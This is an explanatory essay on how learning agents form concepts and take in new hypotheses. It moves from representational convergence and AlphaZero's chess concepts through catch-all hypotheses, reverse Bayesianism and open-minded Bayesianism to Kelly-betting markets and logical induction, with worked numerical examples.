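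Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. When d is much smaller than n, two unrelated d-dimensional representations of n test items score about d/n on CKA, so doubling the width of both networks roughly doubles their chance score. The neighbour-based measure has a chance score of k/(n − 1) for lists of k neighbours, which is 1 per cent in the example and does not depend on width.

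Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks also have more chances to match by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 24 layers each give 576.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions so they no longer match the photographs, and repeating the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. A score counts only if it exceeds a threshold that few of the shuffled scores reach. After this correction, the convergence on global measures largely disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which items were close together, but not in how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

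This conclusion is disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove the global trend, and conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

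Convergence also would not show that the networks had found the one true ontology. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that different models may approach the same statistical description of whatever generates their data, but argues that evidence of similarity does not justify inferring a single underlying reality. A simpler possible explanation for some of the agreement is that both networks learned human concepts from the data, since people took the photographs and wrote the captions.

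These measures don't directly test natural latents either. Suppose one network records a coin's bias as its probability of heads, and another records the logarithm of its odds. Each number can be calculated exactly from the other. But among coins with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the nearest neighbour of the 0.9 coin is the 0.99 coin on the first scale and the 0.5 coin on the second. Agreement about neighbours is evidence of shared concepts, but two networks could have perfectly translatable concepts without it.

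### Chess concepts that people did not have

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so it can be used to test whether an agent forms human chess concepts without human data. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in its network, such as whether a player still has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they trained a probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, on as many as 100,000 positions and tested it on others. Many concepts were hard to read from the untrained network but much easier after about 32,000 training steps. This is good evidence that chess itself, and not only human teaching, leads players to some of these concepts.

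But AlphaZero did not always get closer to human concepts as it grew stronger. A conventional chess program's measure of threats first became easier to read from AlphaZero's network and then harder. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across the layers of another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy was only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers. When a probe fails to find a concept, the network may still encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

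In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal space. To find candidates, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with inferior lines it had considered, and searched for a simple direction along which the chosen line always scored at least as high as the inferior ones.

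They then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in the relevant positions, trained it on some examples, and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter tested novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

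Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final stage. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
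|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three, and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move slightly weakened Black's position, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later.

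The study shows that two players who share a board, a set of rules and a goal can still have different concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early which ideas are relevant to which kinds of position, while AlphaZero makes these connections more freely. Many of the new concepts combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar circumstances, which may be why grandmasters could learn them. The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people couldn't learn, because the researchers selected teachable ones.

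It is also less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that four players are a small sample, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped separate these explanations. Even the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for the bishop concept had in common. The grandmaster who studied that concept improved from zero to two correct answers out of four, and may have learned AlphaZero's concept or a different one that leads to some of the same moves.

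## Why Bayesian updating has no step for adding a hypothesis

The grandmasters in the chess study got their new ideas from AlphaZero's games. Wherever a new hypothesis comes from, an agent has to decide how much credence to give it. Conditionalisation can't determine this, because it only moves credence among the hypotheses the agent already has.

### Why a missing hypothesis can't gain credence

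Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the legally required precautions against food poisoning. If it does, each dish has a 1 per cent chance of containing salmonella. If it doesn't, the chance is 20 per cent. She gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. She then orders five dishes, and her test strips come up positive for all five.

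Bayes' theorem gives her new credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

c′(H) = c(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if H is true. For five positive tests, it is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen takes precautions, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it doesn't. The inspector's credence in precautions falls to about 3 in 10 million, so she is almost certain that the kitchen is negligent.

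But even a negligent kitchen would produce this result only one time in 3,125. The inspector then realises that the strips themselves may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. She can't reach this hypothesis by conditionalising. The formula multiplies her old credence by another number, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays at 0, however well it explains the evidence. If the hypothesis was not on her list, she has no old credence to multiply. She also has no credence left to give it, because her credences in the two original hypotheses already add up to 1. More positive tests would only make her more certain that the kitchen is negligent.

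The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended "Cromwell's rule", which reserves credences of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. The rule stops an agent from dismissing a hypothesis too early, but it could not help the inspector, because she hadn't thought of contaminated strips.

### The catch-all hypothesis

One remedy is to add "something else" to the list of hypotheses, much as bookmakers offer odds on "any other candidate". The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed such a catch-all hypothesis in 1970, and John Earman returned to it in 1992. In Earman's description, scientists "shave off" each new theory from the catch-all, giving it some of the catch-all's credence and leaving the older theories' credences unchanged.

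Suppose the inspector starts with 0.45 for precautions, 0.45 for negligence and 0.1 for something else. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she can take their credence out of the 0.1. But to update on the five tests before then, she needs a likelihood for the catch-all, and "something else" doesn't imply anything about how many tests will be positive. Her new credence depends on what she assumes:

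| Assumed probability of five positive tests under "something else" | New credence in "something else" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.999 |

Her credence in negligence is equally uncertain, since it depends on how much probability the catch-all gets. She can still determine only how probable the explicit hypotheses are relative to each other, and negligence remains 3.2 million times as probable as precautions.

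Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior. Earman worried that later theories would start with smaller and smaller probabilities. If each new theory took half of what remained in a catch-all of 0.1, the tenth would get about 0.0001. Strong evidence can make up for a low prior. If contaminated strips had been the inspector's tenth idea, five positive tests would have raised its probability to about 0.4, leaving aside the other nine ideas and the rest of the catch-all. But it seems arbitrary to give a theory a lower prior because someone thought of it late. Earman also doubted that shaving describes scientific revolutions, which involve radically new theories.

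In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, the philosopher Chloé de Canson argues that the case against catch-alls fails and that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth, which she takes to be gaining the ability to distinguish more possibilities. On this view, contaminated strips would have been part of "something else" all along, and every apparent expansion would really be a refinement. The new hypothesis would get its credence from the catch-all, but the inspector would still have to decide how much, because conditionalisation doesn't determine the amount.

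An agent that has to act also needs a utility for the unknown. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and who assign these discoveries a probability and a utility. Such a person might refuse a new drug because it might have side effects nobody has thought of.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, avoids the need to add hypotheses by including every computable one from the start. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the agent's observations. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and each extra bit halves the weight. In the simplest version, the agent discards every program whose output conflicts with the observations and scales up the weights of the rest.

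Every program has a positive weight, so no computable hypothesis is stuck at probability zero. The agent also can't predict much worse than if it had known the right program from the start. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the agent gives the observations at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that the program gives them. The agent's total surprise is therefore at most 1,000 bits more than if it had known the program, however long it observes.

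The main objection to starting with every possible program as a hypothesis is that it replaces forming concepts with unlimited computation. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits or fewer, and a computer that tested a trillion of them every second would need about 80 billion years. A faster computer wouldn't be enough, because no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce its next prediction. Physicists who want to unify quantum theory and general relativity don't have a complete list of candidate theories to test, and most of their work is constructing a candidate.

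Solomonoff induction can still serve as a standard, even though nobody can carry it out. It implies that a hypothesis someone thinks of late should get the credence it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. The inspector would calculate a prior from the length of "the strips are contaminated", then multiply it by the likelihood of her existing test results under that hypothesis.

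However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, just as the simplicity of Armstrong's reward functions depended on the terms available. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference in length is limited, because a program written in one can be run in the other by adding a translator. But the translator might take hundreds of bits, and each extra bit halves the hypothesis's prior. The choice of language therefore raises again the question of which concepts the agent should start with.

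### Reverse Bayesianism

An agent that starts with a short list of hypotheses needs a rule for adjusting its existing credences when the list grows. Karni and Vierø propose a rule they call reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old credences the same.

Suppose the filmgoer gives "thriller" a credence of 0.6 and "comedy" 0.4. She then realises the film could be a drama and gives that a credence of 0.1. The other two now share 0.9, so "thriller" falls to 0.54 and "comedy" to 0.36, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. In general, if the new hypothesis gets a credence of k, she multiplies each old credence by 1 − k. Conditionalising on "not a drama" would reverse the change, since 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6.

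Karni and Vierø derive the rule from people's preferences among acts. They define a state by the consequence each available act would have. Two acts and two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence increases this to 3² = 9, while discovering a third act instead increases it to 2³ = 8. Under their key axiom for new consequences, discovering a new consequence should not change a person's preference between two acts that have the same result as each other in every newly added state.

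For example, suppose the filmgoer cares only about her expected winnings. Before she thinks of dramas, a ticket that pays £40 for a thriller is worth £24 to her, and so is one that pays £60 for a comedy. Neither ticket pays anything for a drama, so the axiom requires her to stay indifferent between them:

c′(thriller) × 40 = c′(comedy) × 60.

The ratio of her credences must therefore still be 3 to 2. With "drama" at 0.1, each ticket is worth £21.60.

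The rule doesn't set the credence of the new hypothesis. The filmgoer could have given "drama" 0.9, leaving 0.06 for "thriller" and 0.04 for "comedy". Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't set priors either, and that in both cases the missing numbers can come from a person's preferences. This is a fair answer, but the gap matters more when the list of hypotheses keeps growing, because the agent has to choose another number each time it thinks of a new one. With a fixed list, it chooses its priors once, and evidence usually reduces their influence over time. Pettigrew concludes that our response to awareness growth is considerably less constrained than our response to evidence.

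### When a new possibility should change the old ratios

Steele and Stefánsson find the rule compelling in the cases its advocates consider, but deny that rationality always requires it. A new possibility may be relevant to the old hypotheses. Suppose the filmgoer gives "French" and "German" a credence of 0.5 each, and it occurs to her that there might be a German film festival in town. She gives the festival a credence of 0.2 and is certain that the cinema would show a German film during it. If there is no festival, she still considers the languages equally likely. Her credence in "German" is now 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and her credence in "French" is 0.4. The ratio between the two credences has changed, although she has no new information about the film.

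Steele and Stefánsson therefore apply the rule to two hypotheses only when the new possibility is "evidentially irrelevant" to the choice between them. The new possibility is irrelevant if it rules out both hypotheses, or if assuming it leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Drama rules out both thriller and comedy, so their ratio should stay the same. The festival is relevant because it favours German over French.

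Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction gives the right results. In her first example, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give "the landlord" and "Bob" a credence of 0.5 each. You also give "a tenant" 0.5, because Bob is the only tenant you have considered. Then you realise there might be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must both stay equal to "the landlord", the other tenant gets a credence of zero. It seems more sensible to keep "Bob" and "the landlord" equal and let "a tenant" rise.

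In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair 10p coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You then become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. You should keep your credences in "heads" and "tails" equal and lower your credence in "lion". The table shows both ways of making room for the new possibility, with an illustrative credence of 0.2.

| | Singer in the shower | Coin |
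|---|---|---|
| Old credences | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
| Keep the two specific hypotheses equal | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | heads 0.4, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.2 |
| Keep the broader category at 0.5 | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.3, other tenant 0.2 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |
| More sensible response | keep landlord and Bob equal | keep tails at 0.5 |

Steele and Stefánsson did not design their restriction for cases like these. Applying it anyway keeps the specific hypotheses equal in both cases. That works for the singer, but it gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of landing tails.

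The likely reason the two examples differ is that you were already disposed to think a fair coin lands tails half the time, whatever picture it shows, but had no similar view about how often tenants sing in the shower. The old credences and the logical relations between the hypotheses can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both examples. Mahtani concludes that a theory of awareness growth must take account of an agent's dispositions towards propositions it is not yet aware of.

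Defenders of the rule could say that "the singer is a tenant" was a different proposition before you thought of a second tenant, so its credence needn't keep its old ratio to other credences. Mahtani warns that if every change in awareness produced a new set of propositions, the rule would have no content. Defenders could also split the change into two steps, where you first give the hypothesis that the other tenant is singing a credence of zero and then revise it. But the second step can't be conditionalisation, because conditionalisation never raises a credence from zero.

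Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by splitting the process into two stages, first revising the agent's awareness and then extending its beliefs to the new possibilities. He argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. This seems right, but it puts much of the difficulty into the first stage, where someone has to decide which new possibilities correspond to the old ones. De Blanc attempted the same task with maps between ontologies.

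The food inspector faces this difficulty too. Once she is almost sure that the strips are contaminated, she can learn almost nothing about the kitchen from her tests. Her credence that it takes precautions should therefore return from 3 in 10 million to nearly 0.5, which greatly changes the ratio between her credences in precautions and negligence. The rule holds only if her original hypotheses meant "precautions and working strips" and "negligence and working strips", although she had never thought about whether the strips worked.

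A discovery can also rule out an old possibility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise reverse Bayesianism to allow this. When the filmgoer learns that the cinema shows dramas, for instance, they might also realise that it never shows comedies.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn combine the catch-all with reverse Bayesianism's rule about ratios. They call the result open-minded Bayesianism, and it has two versions.

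The "vocal" version uses symbols for the unknown numbers. The catch-all has a prior of τ and a likelihood of x, and the inspector's two original hypotheses each have a prior of (1 − τ) / 2. After the five tests, her credence in each original hypothesis depends on τ and x, but both cancel in the ratio of the two credences.

When she thinks of contaminated strips, she splits the catch-all into this hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. She then gives the new hypothesis a prior, as if it had been there before the tests, and multiplies that prior by the hypothesis's likelihood, which is 1. If the three explicit hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a negligent kitchen with working strips.

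The "silent" version leaves out τ and x by making every credence conditional on the truth being among the explicit hypotheses. This is simpler, but it lets the inspector give the new hypothesis any credence she likes without considering how well it explains her earlier tests. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend using the silent version most of the time and the vocal one whenever the list of hypotheses changes.

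Because the catch-all never has a definite prior, Earman's worry about using it up doesn't arise. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that, as a result, the theory tells an agent what to believe only on the supposition that the truth is on its list. That is a serious limitation for an agent that has to act. Before she thinks of the strips, the inspector may have to decide whether to close the restaurant. To calculate the expected utility of closing it, she needs the probability that something else explains the tests. If she uses her conditional credences instead, she will act as though the catch-all had a probability of zero.

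In standard Bayesian theory, an agent that gives the true hypothesis a positive prior will eventually make the same predictions as that hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism does not preserve this guarantee, because the agent could keep adding false hypotheses that fit past data too closely.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times, and a friend then suggests that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence and will land heads from now on. The friend's hypothesis has a likelihood of 1 for the first ten tosses, compared with 1/1,024 for the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The friend's hypothesis will probably fail soon, but after twenty tosses the friend can propose a new one that fits them all, with a likelihood more than a million times that of the fair-coin hypothesis.

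The paper's remedy is to give new hypotheses no credit for explaining old data, by setting their likelihood for those data equal to the probability the agent had given the data. This protects the agent from the friend, but it would also stop the inspector from using her first five tests as evidence that the strips were contaminated. If she gave contamination a prior of 1/3, its probability would still be 1/3 after those tests. Three more positive tests would then raise it to about 98 per cent.

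### An agent that leaves Flatland

Open-minded Bayesianism adds hypotheses about observations that the agent can already describe. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave changes in the set of possible observations for later work. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues (2024) simulated such a change based on Edwin Abbott's *Flatland*, a story about a two-dimensional world.

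Ongchoco and colleagues describe an agent on a flat grid of 10 by 10 squares that contains one of four rectangles. The agent must identify which one it is. It sees objects only edge-on, as a line, so it has to move around to compare their sides. It loses 0.1 points for each move or turn, gains 2,000 for a correct guess, and loses 1,000 for a wrong one. The agent updates its credences by Bayes' theorem and chooses its actions by a policy, which specifies what to do for each set of credences. Ongchoco and colleagues treat this policy as the agent's knowledge, and measure learning by the computing time needed to find a good one.

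After training the agent, they moved it either to a three-dimensional world, where it could jump up and look down on the object, or to a larger flat 12-by-12 grid. For comparison, they gave another agent a scrambled copy of the old policy, which matched credences to actions at random. Both agents began with the same amount of stored information, but only the first agent's could be useful. The table gives the average learning times over 1,000 runs.

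| New world | Starting with the old policy | Starting with the scrambled policy |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |
| Larger flat grid | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |

The old policy made learning almost nine times as fast on the larger flat grid but made no detectable difference in the three-dimensional world. Ongchoco and colleagues propose this comparison as a way to distinguish extending old knowledge from starting again. They call an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches an agent something the agent could not have worked out from what it already knew. Seeing red for the first time would qualify, but tasting an avocado and raspberry milkshake probably would not for someone who already knows the separate tastes.

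Total learning time doesn't show which kind of change has occurred. The agent learned fastest in three dimensions, because it only had to jump up and look down, but its policy changed more there than on the larger grid. The researchers measured this by comparing the probabilities of the agent's actions before and after each move, giving more weight to the squares it visited most often. The average change was 0.024 in the three-dimensional world and 0.004 on the larger grid.

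However, the old policy may have been no help in three dimensions simply because the new task was so easy. If the researchers had kept the agent in its flat world and given it a button that displayed the object's name, it would probably have learned to press the button equally quickly with either policy, without any new kind of experience. A three-dimensional task that was still difficult from above would help separate these explanations. Ongchoco and colleagues suggest testing a graded range of worlds, with more dimensions, colours or squares.

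The simulation also doesn't show an agent forming the concept of a third dimension, because the researchers included the upper layer in the set of states from the start. They made jumping and looking down have no effect in the flat world. The agent considered the same four rectangles in both worlds and began by giving them equal credences, so the ratios between those credences stayed the same after the move, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But what the agent had learned about identifying the rectangles was no longer useful.

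## Beliefs as market prices: betting markets and logical induction

One can also represent an agent's credences as prices in a betting market. In the simplest such market, each hypothesis has a bettor who believes it, and money moves between bettors exactly as Bayes' theorem moves credence between hypotheses. More complex markets can admit new bettors later.

### Kelly betting and Bayes' theorem

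Suppose two of the food inspector's colleagues bet on her tests. Mary is sure the kitchen takes precautions, so she gives each dish a 1 per cent chance of testing positive. Tom is sure the kitchen is negligent, so he gives each dish a 20 per cent chance. They start with £50 each. Before every test they can buy "positive" shares, which pay £1 if the result is positive, and "negative" shares, which pay £1 if it isn't.

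Tom would maximise his expected winnings by putting all his money on whichever share he thought too cheap. But if he did this every time, one wrong guess would leave him with nothing. A Kelly bettor instead maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes it grow fastest in the long run. In a market like this one, that means dividing all one's money between the outcomes in proportion to one's credences. Tom spends 20 per cent of his money on positive shares and 80 per cent on negative ones, whatever they cost. (This is less reckless than it sounds, because one share of each kind always pays £1 and is therefore as good as cash.)

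*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes a market where everyone bets like this. Suppose bettor i has wealth wᵢ and credence pᵢ in the event, total wealth is 1, and m is the price of a share that pays 1 if the event happens.

1. Bettor i spends pᵢwᵢ on these shares and so gets pᵢwᵢ / m of them.
2. The bettors trade only with each other, so if the event happens, the winning shares must pay out everyone's wealth, which is 1. The sum of pᵢwᵢ / m is therefore 1, and m = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ. The price is the average of the bettors' credences, weighted by wealth.
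3. If the event happens, bettor i ends up with wᵢ × pᵢ / m.

The last formula is Bayes' theorem, with wealth in place of credence, the bettor's credence in place of the likelihood, and the price in place of the probability of the evidence. If the event doesn't happen, the same reasoning gives wᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − m), which also matches Bayes' theorem.

Before the first test, the price of a positive share is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.105, or 10.5p.

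| | Mary | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money before the test | £50.00 | £50.00 | £100.00 |
| Spent on positive shares at 10.5p | £0.50 | £10.00 | £10.50 |
| Spent on negative shares at 89.5p | £49.50 | £40.00 | £89.50 |
| Money after a positive result | £4.76 | £95.24 | £100.00 |
| Money after a negative result | £55.31 | £44.69 | £100.00 |

After one positive result, an inspector who started with equal credences would give precautions a credence of 0.0476, which is Mary's share of the money. The next positive share costs 19.1p, because Tom's opinion now counts for much more. After five positive results, Mary has about 0.003p left. The price changes because money moves from Mary to Tom, even though neither of them changes their mind.

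Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 bettors who started with equal wealth and had fixed credences drawn at random between 0 and 1. The event had a 50% chance of occurring in each of 150 rounds, and the price closely followed the proportion of rounds in which it had occurred so far. In one run, the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds. The richest bettors were then those with credences near two thirds, and the distribution of wealth matched the Bayesian posterior almost perfectly.

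The market also never does much worse than its best bettor. When something happens that the market or a bettor gave probability p, their surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. If the market's total surprise is L and bettor i's is Lᵢ, that bettor's share of the money has gone from wᵢ to wᵢ × 2^(L − Lᵢ). No share can exceed 1, so L can exceed Lᵢ by at most log₂(1/wᵢ). For a bettor who started with a thousandth of the money, that is about 10 bits, however many rounds they play. The same calculation with a starting share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ gives the limit of 1,000 bits for Solomonoff induction.

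The match with Bayes' theorem depends on how people bet. Many real gamblers stake only a fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to staking the full Kelly amount with a credence between one's own and the market price. When their simulated bettors staked a fifth of the full amount, the price kept fluctuating, as if earlier rounds gradually counted for less.

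So far the market does only what Bayes' theorem does. A bettor with no money can't win any, just as a hypothesis with no credence can't gain any, and the inspector's market has no price for contaminated strips. The market also requires every bettor to have a credence in every event and every round to end with a result that everyone can see. Logical induction drops both requirements.

### Logical induction

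People are often uncertain about things they could in principle work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it requires that if A implies B, your credence in B is at least as high as your credence in A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so the theory requires you to be certain of it before doing any calculation. The same problem affects new scientific theories, whose consequences take time to work out.

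*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) models a reasoner's credences as prices in a market for all the sentences of some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share of a sentence is worth £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75p on a given day means a credence of 0.75 that day.

The reasoner learns which sentences are proven from a deductive process, which publishes a finite list of them each day and never removes any. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should do better than wait for this list, just as mathematicians are often confident of a result for years before anyone proves it.

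A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including today's. The rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the number of shares traded. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n³.

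A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has yet proven or refuted, so its holdings can be worth different amounts in different plausible worlds. A plausible world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that fits the sentences proven so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, counting cash spent and received, has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and the worlds plausible on each day.

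Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50p every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could plausibly have lost before then is £4.50. By day 1,000 the trader is £500 ahead and still gaining 50p a day, so it exploits the market. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 and so on might also win every time, but it wouldn't count as exploiting the market if its possible losses had no limit.

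A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it, given the deductive process. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, presents it as a partial solution to the problem of reasoners who don't know everything their beliefs imply. A traditional argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. By that standard, a bookmaker can exploit you merely by knowing a logical fact that you don't. The logical induction criterion is a weaker standard, because it only rules out exploitation by a bookmaker who finds the bets efficiently and keeps winning.

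Unlike Mary and Tom, traders don't need an opinion about what will happen. If a sentence costs 40p and its negation costs 50p, a trader can buy both for 90p and be sure of getting £1, even if it knows nothing about what the sentence means. Another trader might know only that two sentences can't both be true. Garrabrant and colleagues think the theory works partly because each trader can correct one small mistake in the prices without having a model of everything else.

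### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that calculates the prices of one. The algorithm has to set prices that none of the infinitely many efficient traders can exploit.

The algorithm begins by listing the efficient traders. No general test can tell whether a program is efficient, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs the program in the kth pair for no more steps than its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, trader k does nothing that day. The list therefore includes every efficient trader and no inefficient ones.

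A component called Budgeter then limits each trader's losses. Suppose a trader has a budget of £5 and is £3 down in some plausible world, leaving it £2. If today's trade could lose £4 in that world, Budgeter halves the whole trade. A trader that would have used up its budget in some plausible world has to stop trading. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need, so the algorithm runs a separate copy of each trader for each budget of £1, £2, £3 and so on.

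TradingFirm combines all these copies into one large trader. It ignores trader k until day k, so on day n it includes only the first n traders. It multiplies the trades of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. For example, the copy of trader 3 with a £2 budget counts for 1/32 of its full size. These weights keep the firm's own possible losses below a fixed limit, since

the sum of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × b over all k and b = 2,

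so the firm can never be more than £2 down. But if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm would exploit it too. Suppose the successful trader is number 10 and needs a budget of £5. The firm receives 1/32,768 of its gains and loses at most £2 on everyone else. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.

The algorithm therefore only needs prices that TradingFirm can't exploit. The market-maker, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, takes the firm's strategy for the day as input and then sets the prices. Suppose the firm trades in only one sentence and buys 0.3 − 0.5m shares at a price of m pounds. At 20p it would buy 0.2 shares, and at 80p it would sell 0.1. At 60p it wouldn't trade, so MarketMaker sets the price at 60p.

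With many sentences, the order for each one can depend on the prices of all the others. MarketMaker then considers the rule

new price = old price + shares the firm would buy at the old prices,

where selling counts as buying a negative number and any result below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1. This rule turns each set of prices into another set of prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade in a sentence, buys it for the full £1, or sells it for nothing. It can't gain by any of these.

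The traders' strategies must be continuous so that the market-maker can always find a suitable price. A sentence might state, for example, that its own price today is below 50p. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50p and sold otherwise would be right at any price, so no price would satisfy the market-maker. A continuous trader must gradually reduce its order as the price approaches 50p, so at some price near there it stops trading.

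MarketMaker only approximates the right prices, trying one set of fractions after another until the firm could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ pounds on day n (50p on the first day, 25p on the second, and so on). These gains total less than £1, so neither the firm nor any efficient trader can exploit the market. The market-maker takes the other side of every trade, so it too can lose less than £1 in total, whereas in the Kelly market the bettors won each other's money.

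### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many good properties from the criterion. They usually prove a property by showing that a market without it would let some efficient trader profit without limit.

The prices eventually settle at values that obey the laws of probability. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40p and 60p, a trader could keep buying at 40p and selling at 60p forever. If two sentences couldn't both be true, but the price of "one or the other" stayed below the sum of their prices, a trader could profit every day by buying the combined sentence and selling the separate ones.

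A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can verify them. For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but proving it may mean running the program for years. If the market kept underpricing these sentences, a trader could buy them and profit when they were proved. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach £1 as n grows, even if its proof arrives much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

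When efficient traders can't find a pattern to use, prices match how often the claims are true. Suppose nobody can efficiently predict certain very late digits of π. Then the price of "this digit is a 7", before the deductive process settles that digit, gets closer to 10p for later and later digits.

All these results concern the limit, and none specifies how long the market takes to reach sensible prices. The market could price everything absurdly for its first million days and still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can't make unlimited gains from a finite number of bad days. There is also no general way to compute a day by which a logical inductor will be confident of a given theorem. If there were, a program could decide whether any sentence was provable by checking whether its price had risen by that day, and no program can decide this for arithmetic.

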